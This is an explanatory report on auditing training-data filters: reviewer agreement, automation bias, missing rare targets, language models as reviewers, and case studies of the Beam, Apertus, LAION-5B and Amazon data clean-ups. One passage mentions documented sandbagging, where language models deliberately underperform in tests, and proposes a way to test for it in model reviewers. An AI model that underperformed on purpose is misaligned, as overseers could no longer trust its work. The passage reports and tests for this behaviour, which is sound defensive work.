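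Insurers' records have a gap because insurers learn whether a claim is fraudulent only if they investigate it. Many investigate only the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. If a model wrongly gives low scores to a new kind of fraud, nobody investigates those claims and the model never gets better at detecting them. Checking claims entirely at random would fix this, but where 0.2 percent of claims are fraudulent, 1,000 random checks would find only about two frauds.

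In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) propose a compromise in which the insurer selects claims at random, but with a probability proportional to the predicted probability of fraud. A claim rated at 40 percent is 20 times as likely to be investigated as one rated at 2 percent, though either could be chosen. In their simulations, a model trained on claims selected this way appeared to learn the true relation between a claim's features and fraud, while a model trained only on the top-ranked claims could learn a wrong one.

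Nobody reports when a training filter removes good data or keeps bad data. A team that retrains its classifier on past deletions would therefore be treating the classifier's earlier predictions as confirmed labels.

The remedy is easier for a curator than for a shop, which has to risk money to learn whether a blocked purchase was honest. A curator can get the missing labels by auditing a sample of deleted and kept documents, without training a model on any of them. If part of the sample were chosen in proportion to the scores, reviewers would find more of the harmful documents per hour of reading and would still read some low-scoring ones.

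## How reliable the human reviewers are

An audit treats the reviewer's verdict as the right answer, so a careless reviewer can make a filter look better or worse than it is. Fraud teams can sometimes check their analysts' decisions against what later happened to the money. Curators of training data have no such record, so they usually have to compare reviewers with one another.

### Agreement beyond chance

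Suppose two people check the same 100 flagged documents. Each marks ten as harmful, but only five of those are the same documents. They agree on 90 of the 100, counting the 85 that both cleared. That sounds good, but two people who each marked ten documents at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance:

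$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

If each reviewer had marked 50 documents for deletion and they had agreed on 45 of them, raw agreement would still be 90 percent, but kappa would be 0.80. In the first case, whichever reviewer the curator follows, the other would have kept half of the deleted documents.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two people, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings. For all three measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The first four rows of the table come from tweets that native speakers labeled for Tonneau and colleagues. The last three come from earlier studies collected in *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023).

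| Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Tweet is hateful, offensive or neutral | κ = 0.50 |
| Hateful tweet is violent or not | κ = 0.65 |
| Tweet contains adult content | κ = 0.71 |
| Tweet is a scam | κ = 0.25 |
| Wikipedia discussion comment is toxic | α = 0.5 |
| Text is hate speech, judged by researchers who knew the definition | α = 0.38 |
| Toxicity of a tweet on a four-point scale | κ = 0.25 |

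The two reviewers who checked refusals for Habibi and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.57, which is typical. Raw agreement on the scam labels was above 97 percent, but only because scams are rare and every reviewer cleared nearly everything. Agreement on hate speech ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish under the same instructions, so a curator should measure agreement separately for each language.

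### Mistakes and differences of opinion

A reviewer who skims past the one dangerous paragraph in a long document has made a mistake, and a second reading may correct it. Two reviewers who disagree about whether mocking a religion attacks its believers may both have read carefully, and they will probably disagree next time too. A curator can tell mistakes from differences in judgment by giving reviewers some of their earlier items again, without the old verdicts. If a reviewer changes a verdict, at least one of the two verdicts was probably a mistake. If the reviewers all repeat their earlier verdicts and still disagree with one another, they are applying different rules.

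Some of these differences depend on who the reviewers are. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group. The LGBTQ raters were more likely than the control group to mark comments as toxic. The African American raters marked more identity attacks, profanity and threats but fewer insults, and did not differ significantly on toxicity overall. All these differences were small. Where the groups disagreed strongly, though, the control group marked more comments as toxic.

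*ModelCitizens* (2025) found a similar pattern in posts aimed at particular groups. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but they rated posts about Asian people as less toxic, so no single adjustment would correct outsiders' ratings for every group.

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), white and Black annotators did not differ in how offensive they found posts in African American English. But conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, tended to rate such posts as more racist. The beliefs of a demographically balanced team could therefore still skew its labels for these posts, which filters already delete too often.

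Adding reviewers makes the verdict more predictable but does not remove this kind of disagreement. If 60 percent of possible reviewers would call a document harmful, the majority on a panel of three will call it harmful 65 percent of the time, and the majority on a panel of 25 will do so about 85 percent of the time. With either panel, 40 percent of possible reviewers would still disagree that the document is harmful.

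Sending disputes to a senior person has a similar limit. When one human moderator on Reddit reversed another's decision, the moderator who reversed it had been in the role 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experienced moderators correcting newer ones, but it could equally reflect who has the authority to overrule whom. Tonneau and colleagues had one researcher recheck every tweet that any annotator had marked as hateful. That makes labels consistent but applies one person's reading of the rule to the whole dataset.

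### What a visible flag does to a reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested it on 27 radiologists, who each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

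| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

False flags are closer to the problem a data curator faces, and experience protected readers better against them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23 percent of readings, down from 63 percent without the marks. Very experienced readers did so in 63 percent of readings with or without them. Each group made only 30 such readings per condition, so these figures are uncertain.

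Reviewers can also miss problems when a machine has wrongly cleared an item before they see it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, mammogram readers' sensitivity to cancers fell from 71 to 39 percent when an AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find, and they spent less time looking at the cancers.

People who label text follow suggestions too. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowd workers to tag 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccines and community health, with five workers assigned to each excerpt. Without suggestions, the majority chose 40 percent of the tags that GPT-4 would have given. Among workers who saw GPT-4's tags, this rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the screen displayed them. These workers were no faster, though they also had an extra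 question to answer.

The tags are matters of interpretation, so nobody can say how many of the changes were mistakes. But the suggestions changed the apparent findings. The tag for people who based their vaccine decisions on data went from four excerpts to 19. GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's tags rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own tags had not changed. Seeing the same suggestions also raises agreement between reviewers, so a high kappa is weak evidence of accuracy if everyone saw the same flag.

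Showing reviewers a model's prediction can distort the evaluation of a cleaned dataset. *Learning From How Humans Correct* (Guo, 2021) describes a company's collection of about two million labelled texts, in which a model disagreed with 300,000 of the labels. People relabelled those texts after seeing both the old label and the model's prediction. Accuracy then rose from 83.3 to 91.7 percent, but 5,880 of the 40,000 test labels had been redone in the same way, so some of the gain may come from reviewers adopting the model's answers. A separate human check of 5,000 texts also showed a large improvement, so the relabelling probably did help.

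Some reviewers do not defer to the model. The student annotators in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) corrected many wrong suggestions, including 101 that mislabelled a post as supporting a measure. These errors were easy for a person to see because particular words had triggered them.

Reviewers are also more likely to accept an AI's errors when disagreeing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some only had to say whether a figure was wrong, while others also had to supply the right one, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Michigan's plan to require a manager's approval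 for disagreeing with the fraud software would have created a similar incentive to agree.

The simplest remedy is to hide the detector's label, and the control group in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment shows how much difference this can make. A weaker version is to show reviewers the label only after they have made a first decision. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people who read X-rays this way gained 13.4 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong. Students gained 13.0 and lost 9.6. On these figures, feedback improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 26 percent of the time, or 42 percent for students. Many filters have lower precision than that on web text, although reviewers might learn to discount a detector that is usually wrong.

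Hiding the score isn't enough if reviewers know that every document in the queue was flagged. A curator can mix in unflagged documents so that reviewers can't tell from the queue whether a document was flagged. Reviewing the unflagged documents also gives some information about what the detector missed.

### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of searches containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. Experts show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed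 a much higher percentage of these cancers during normal work than six of them did when they read all 100 cases as one set.

A meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but they were no worse at telling targets from other items. The average may be too high because effects were larger in smaller studies. There was no sign that professionals were less affected than novices.

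Most of these studies used images, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on people reading flagged documents, but the conditions are similar. In the first section's hypothetical corpus, 8 percent of the flagged documents were unwanted. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a similar share, in which students looked for cancerous cells in pictures of blood, knowing that only 10 percent of the pictures showed one. They missed 51 percent of the pictures that did. If a reviewer missed half of the harmful documents, the range in which review is worthwhile in the worked example would shrink from 2–42 percent to about 4–14 percent.

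Taking a majority vote of seven students made the miss rate slightly worse. If each person independently finds a target with probability *p*, a majority of three finds it with probability:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For *p* = 0.4, this is only 0.35. Voting makes the more common answer more certain, and here the more common answer was wrong.

Reviewers may also make the opposite mistake. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people widen a category as its members become rare. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment in which people began to call purple dots blue once blue dots became uncommon. A reviewer who rarely sees a real threat might similarly start to count rude jokes as threats. Curators need to test their own reviewers on documents with known answers to find out which way those reviewers are drifting.

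### Seeding, second readers and recalibration

Adding known cases to the queue can also make people more alert. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched 150 displays for rare letters. They found 75.6 percent of the targets in those displays when 50 extra displays that always contained a target were mixed in, compared with 68.0 percent without them. False alarms did not rise significantly. In another of the paper's experiments, however, the extra displays did not help people find a letter that never appeared in them. A curator would therefore have to add known examples of every kind of harmful text that reviewers should look for.

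Tonneau and colleagues put four known positives into each batch of 2,500 tweets and returned the batch to any annotator who missed them. This check catches annotators who have stopped paying attention, but four in 2,500 is too few to make positives seem common.

Two independent readers are the usual alternative. If each independently missed half the harmful documents, and the curator deleted anything that either marked as harmful, the pair would miss a quarter. The real gain is smaller, because paired readers tend to miss the same targets, according to evidence cited by Chen and Howe (2016) in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They compared paired readers with single readers who spent the time saved by skipping the second reading on seeded cases. The single readers found more targets but raised more false alarms, and were about as good as the pairs at telling targets from non-targets.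 Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

Epping and colleagues tested a cheaper remedy with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Of the unlabelled pictures, 20 percent showed cancerous cells. A third of the pictures people saw had known answers, which the platform revealed after each response. When half of these showed cancerous cells, instead of 20 percent, people missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms.

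Another part of the experiment asked for a probability in place of a yes or no. Since rarity mostly changes people's threshold, software can move the threshold back afterwards. The researchers used the pictures with known answers to fit α and β in this formula, which turns a stated probability *p* into a corrected one *f*:

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

With α and β both equal to 1, for example, a stated 35 percent becomes 59 percent. Correcting each person's answers, averaging nine people's answers for each picture, and then correcting the averages gave a miss rate of about 9 percent, compared with 28 percent for the combined yes-or-no answers, and a false alarm rate of about 3 percent. Without the second correction, the miss rate was around 55 percent.

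Inattention may explain some of the misses that no formula can correct. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Shorter sessions might help reviewers of training data, but nobody has tested this on them.

### Reading violent and abusive material

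Reviewing can also harm the reviewer. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said that viewing violent material had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement doesn't establish how often the work causes such harm or how much exposure is safe. Because of the risk, Tonneau and colleagues screened their annotators, warned them about the content and let them withdraw at any time.

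Ranking the queue by a detector's score exposes reviewers to hateful tweets more often. About one in 22 of the highest-scoring tweets in the study was hateful. At the assumed speed of 100 tweets an hour, a reviewer would read about 36 hateful tweets in an eight-hour day, compared with two or three in a random sample. Using three reviewers per tweet triples the number of times each one is read. Seeding adds further exposure, since the added cases work only if they resemble the real ones.

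The review cost *h* should include this harm as well as wages. If the harm raised *h* from 0.1 to 0.3 in the worked example, the range worth reviewing would narrow from 2–42 percent to 4–32 percent. That strengthens the case for automatically deleting abusive web pages of little value, with occasional small audits by people who have agreed to do them. Human review is harder to avoid when a curator is building an abuse detector, because the detector needs correct labels on this material.

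### Language models as reviewers

Using a language model spares people exposure to harmful material and costs far less. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human and model labels for hate speech on TikTok. A GPT model labelled 25,000 items for $29, or about a tenth of a cent each, while 530 human labels cost $44, or about 8 cents each. Tonneau and colleagues assume that human review costs $20 an hour and covers 100 tweets an hour, which works out to 20 cents per verdict, or 60 cents per tweet with three reviewers.

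Four types of classifier were trained on the GPT labels and, separately, on a full set of human labels that cost $316. Three of the four did better with the GPT labels. At 8 cents each, $316 buys about 3,800 human labels, so the GPT set was probably more than six times as large, which may explain the advantage. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a single GPT label is better than a single human label.

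The classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on GPT labels had confidence above 90 percent in 11 to 30 percent of their errors, compared with 2 to 14 percent for those trained on human labels. A team that sends only low-confidence cases to people would therefore catch fewer of the errors that come from training on model labels. The language models also flagged too much content about border control. The GPT model and a second model differed by 25 to 36 points on groups of posts that relied heavily on metaphor.

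*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared models with human reviewers at judging whether videos were suitable for advertisers to appear beside. The human reviewers were more accurate, particularly on complex or nuanced cases, but the models were much cheaper. Newer models may have narrowed the gap in accuracy, though GPT-5.1's precision was too low for it to replace the human reviewers of the tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' study.

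Model reviewers don't share some human weaknesses. If a model judges each document without the earlier ones in its context, a long run of harmless documents can't make it more likely to miss a harmful one. But it repeats its mistakes across the whole corpus, and a second copy will tend to make the same ones, so high agreement between two runs of one model is weak evidence of accuracy.

A model might also work less carefully because of the task's apparent purpose. Researchers have documented language models that deliberately underperform in tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

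That doesn't show that a model would review flagged documents less carefully if it knew the review was for a safety filter, but a curator can easily test this. The curator can give the model the same known documents twice, described once as part of a safety filter and once as ordinary cataloguing, and compare how many harmful ones it finds. If the set includes 200 harmful documents, a drop from finding 90 percent of them to finding 80 percent would usually be clear.

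## What developers and dataset builders report doing

In the 55 technical reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed, people choose the rules, label examples and look at samples, while software decides what happens to each document. Developers' newer accounts of their training data mostly describe the same division.

### Choosing rules by looking at what they delete

The AI company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters, in November 2026. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its developers started with 245 billion web pages and removed exact duplicates, which left 97 billion documents. They divided these into maths, code, other science and technology, general English, and other languages, so that each group could have its own filters.

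To find good filtering rules, they had a language model score the quality of several thousand random documents from each group. Software then tried out many possible rules and calculated the efficiency of each one:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{average quality of kept text} - \text{average quality of all text}}{\text{share of text removed}}$$

Random deletion has an expected efficiency of zero. Before adopting a rule, the developers looked at documents it would remove and documents it would keep, and sometimes adjusted the threshold or chose a less efficient rule. They then repeated the search on the remaining documents until further rules offered too little gain.

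By treating technical text separately, Reflection kept about 1.8 trillion tokens of technical web text that a standard set of web filters would have removed. That was 80 to 88 percent of the technical web text it kept. It would amount to about 1.5 billion documents if they were as long on average as those in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus. These figures depend on Reflection's own judgement of what was worth keeping.

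Reflection also measured the error rates of some filters. One filter detects pages on which the software that transcribes scanned documents repeated the same text over and over. Because such pages are rare, the developers sampled suspicious pages more heavily and weighted each page by the inverse of its chance of selection. A page with a one in ten chance therefore counted as ten pages. The filter had 89.5 percent precision and 92 percent recall, and flagged only 0.06 percent of clean pages. These figures imply that about one page in 180 had the fault. A curator could audit a filter for rare dangerous text in the same way.

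Reflection's report is much less detailed about safety filtering. It describes automated filtering to "detect, remove, or redact" content, including sexual material and sensitive personal data. It doesn't give the filter's error rates or the share of text removed, or mention anyone checking the deletions, so readers can't tell how well the filtering worked.

Beam scored 52 percent on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.1 percent for human experts, so its filtering evidently left a lot of virology knowledge in place. Reflection says its future filters will target individual harms. OpenAI had already filtered dangerous biology and chemistry out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025.

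### Labels for testing a classifier

Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a language model whose training data and code are public. According to *Apertus* (2025), the model's toxicity filter scored web documents in nine languages and deleted the 5 percent with the highest scores in each language. The filter's classifiers were trained on datasets in which half the examples were toxic, so their scores would have been poor estimates of the probability that a document on the open web was toxic. Deleting a fixed share avoids that problem because it uses only the ranking of the documents.

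However, a fixed share does not adjust to the amount of toxic text. If 2.1 to 4.1 percent of the pages were toxic, as in the collections that Mendu and colleagues measured, 18 to 58 percent of the deleted documents would be harmless even if the classifiers ranked every document perfectly. The Apertus team used a broader definition of toxicity, which would lower those figures, but real classifiers also make ranking mistakes, which would raise them.

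Most of the classifiers' labels came from a dataset that Arnett, Jones and colleagues built for filtering public-domain text, described in *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024). They warn that such text differs from web pages in both form and content. The Apertus team chose the best version of each classifier using held-out examples from the same labelled data, but those examples can't show how often the classifier is wrong about web pages. In another indirect check, reported in *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a new toxicity classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective API's on 50,000 web documents. This shows that the two detectors behave similarly, and they may also make similar mistakes.

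People had a more direct role in a later stage of Apertus's training. The team wanted to separate ideologically controversial prompts from those with a single correct answer, so that a judge model could grade answers to the controversial ones against a charter of values. Volunteers at the two universities supplied 800 labels, which the team used to evaluate, calibrate and compare several classifiers, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). The team then used the chosen classifier to label the full dataset.

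That classifier matched the volunteers' labels 73 percent of the time. Any two volunteers agreed with each other only 66 percent of the time, and all of them agreed on just 52 percent of the prompts, so having people label every prompt might not have produced much better results. Mistakes also did little harm, because a wrongly flagged prompt stayed in the data and only had its answers graded by a different standard.

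### Side effects of automatic deletion

The Apertus team also tested the effect of one kind of automatic deletion, though it was done for legal reasons rather than safety. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model twice, once on all of Tulu 3 and once without the examples whose licences they could not accept. Without those examples, the average score across 13 tests fell from 0.443 to 0.417, and the score on one version of a general-knowledge test fell from 0.513 to 0.253.

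On a multilingual version of the same test, the score fell only from 0.529 to 0.500, so the deletion may have reduced the model's ability to answer in a particular way more than it reduced its knowledge. Licence rules can remove whole sources at once, whereas Reddy and colleagues deleted 20 percent of the same collection based on individual scores and saw little change in maths results. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the difference is consistent with clustered deletions doing more harm than scattered ones.

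The team's software replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers in web text with neutral markers. To avoid another side effect, they did not run it on maths and code, where such rules often produce false positives. They made this decision by source, so nobody had to check each flagged string of digits.

A developer can sometimes correct an imbalance caused by filtering without restoring the removed data. OpenAI reported in 2022 that filtering the training images for DALL-E 2, its image generator, had changed the balance between men and women in the data. The company corrected this by reweighting, which makes some of the remaining examples count for more in training. If a filter removed 20 percent of the pictures of women and 10 percent of the pictures of men, for example, giving each remaining picture of a woman 12.5 percent more weight would restore the original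 balance.

Reweighting works because many pictures of women remain after filtering. If a filter deletes every picture of a rare kind of clothing, there is nothing left to reweight, and if it leaves two, reweighting only trains the model on those two more often. Developers also have to notice an imbalance before they can correct it, and a change in the share of women is much easier to notice than the loss of a rare subject.

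### LAION-5B and lists of known images

It can be unlawful and harmful for an ordinary reviewer to open an item flagged as child sexual abuse material. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each paired with text. The non-profit LAION built it, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION (2023) reports that the dataset contains links rather than the images themselves, and that the organisation had already applied its own filters.

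Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been pointing out such images in posts on online forums since April 2023. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, told Tech Policy Press that his team began work in September after an outside party reported a problem and failed to get anyone to act. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, most American institutions, including Thiel's team, cannot legally view such material to verify it.

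The team could search without looking because child protection organisations keep lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from known abuse images. There are two main types:

- A **cryptographic hash** identifies exact copies of a file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different code.
- A **perceptual hash** changes only slightly when someone resizes or compresses an image. Software treats two images as a match if their codes are close enough, so the method needs a threshold.

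Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used both types, along with classifiers and a search for images that resembled known ones. According to Gizmodo, Microsoft's perceptual hashing tool, PhotoDNA, found 3,226 suspected instances of abuse material. The researchers did not view the material. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they reported the matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible. The researchers identified 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse material.

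LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it had computed cryptographic hashes for the images in early 2023 to protect the dataset from tampering, so it could compare those hashes with lists of known material without opening a link.

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
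|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Links removed | | 2,236 |

The matches add up to 2,861, more than the 2,236 links, so the lists presumably overlapped. The links include the 1,008 that the Stanford team had found working, and LAION thinks the others were probably dead.

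An exact hash match leaves almost no doubt that two files are the same. MD5, one of the hash types LAION used, has 2¹²⁸ possible values. Comparing 16.2 million listed hashes with 5.85 billion images makes about 10¹⁷ pairs, and the chance of even one accidental match among them is less than one in a billion trillion. The remaining doubt is whether the file belonged on the list, which trained staff at a child protection organisation can judge much better than a data curator. Opening the link would add almost nothing to the decision, so deletion without review is clearly right.

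LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper limit on the links to abuse material known to its partners. The dataset could contain more abuse material, because hash lists can't identify images that no organisation has catalogued, and exact hashes miss resized copies. Thiel used classifiers and similarity searches to find many new candidates, which outside bodies then verified.

### Deleting more than the matches

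LAION also used the matches to set a threshold for its own classifier, which scores how likely an image is to be unsafe. Nearly all the matched images scored above 0.95, and most scored above 0.99. One version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out every image with a score above 0.95 whose text also contains suspicious keywords. This removed about 65 million images, or roughly 29,000 for each match on the hash lists. A stricter version removed 176 million by lowering the threshold to 0.45. LAION chose that threshold after looking at earlier samples of the dataset. LAION reports that the cleaned dataset has 5.53 billion pairs, but these removals account for only part of the drop in size.

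The classifier could rank the abuse images near the top but not separate them from tens of millions of others. A rule that removed only images scoring 0.95 or higher would also have missed 92 suspected abuse images for which Stanford supplied hashes.

Removing harmless links along with the suspect ones also made the clean-up safer to share. Many people already had copies of the original dataset and could have used a published list of the 2,236 suspect links to find illegal images. Instead, they can compare the old and new versions and remove tens of millions of links at once, without learning which few were suspect.

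LAION did have people check 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported. The linked images might reveal private information about children but were not illegal. Many did not seem to contain anything sensitive, but LAION removed all the matching links. By the cost formulas, the check was unnecessary if LAION was going to remove the links whatever it found.

Smaller datasets can contain a much higher concentration of such material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, reports in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that it found nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images and other harmful images of minors in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures. That is about one in 1,000, compared with one in 2.6 million for the matches in LAION-5B, although the two counts use different definitions. Researchers had used NudeNet to build nudity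 detectors, so the data used to build safety filters can also need checking. The charity combined image matching with manual review by its staff, which is feasible for a dataset of that size.

### A million false matches

In 2025, Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web for known child abuse material before training its models. It removed 1,098,047 flagged items and reported them to NCMEC. After people reviewed the items, Amazon told US Senator Chuck Grassley that 99.6 percent were false positives. The reviewers confirmed 4,376 as abuse material.

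Amazon said it compared hashes with a database of known material but used an "over-inclusive threshold", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). Exact matching has no such threshold, so Amazon was presumably using perceptual hashes and accepting loose matches. If Amazon scanned ten billion items, for example, wrongly flagging one in 9,000 would produce about 1.1 million false positives.

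Deleting every flagged item was still reasonable. If one flagged item in 250 is a real case, deletion is better as long as leaving an abuse image in the training data does at least 250 times as much damage as losing a harmless picture. This condition is easy to meet because a single picture contributes so little to a model trained on billions.

Reporting every flagged item to NCMEC was a different decision from deleting it, because each report can take up investigators' time and may lead them to suspect an innocent person. Amazon later retracted 1,093,671 reports. Authorised reviewers could have checked the items after the automatic deletion but before the reports went out. At ten seconds per item, checking the whole set would have taken about 3,050 hours, or roughly two months for a team of ten. Starting with the closest matches would have got most of the genuine cases to investigators sooner.

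Amazon's figures are unusually informative because they come from a review of every flagged item, which few accounts of training data describe. But the figures are self-reported and cover only flagged items, and outsiders cannot inspect Amazon's training data as Thiel's team inspected LAION-5B.

Automatic deletion can also destroy evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that child safety officials complained that Amazon had not said where the material came from, which could make it harder to find perpetrators and protect victims. A curator who deletes illegal images unseen should first record each one's web address, hash and time of collection, so that the authorities can trace it without anyone on the data team opening the file.
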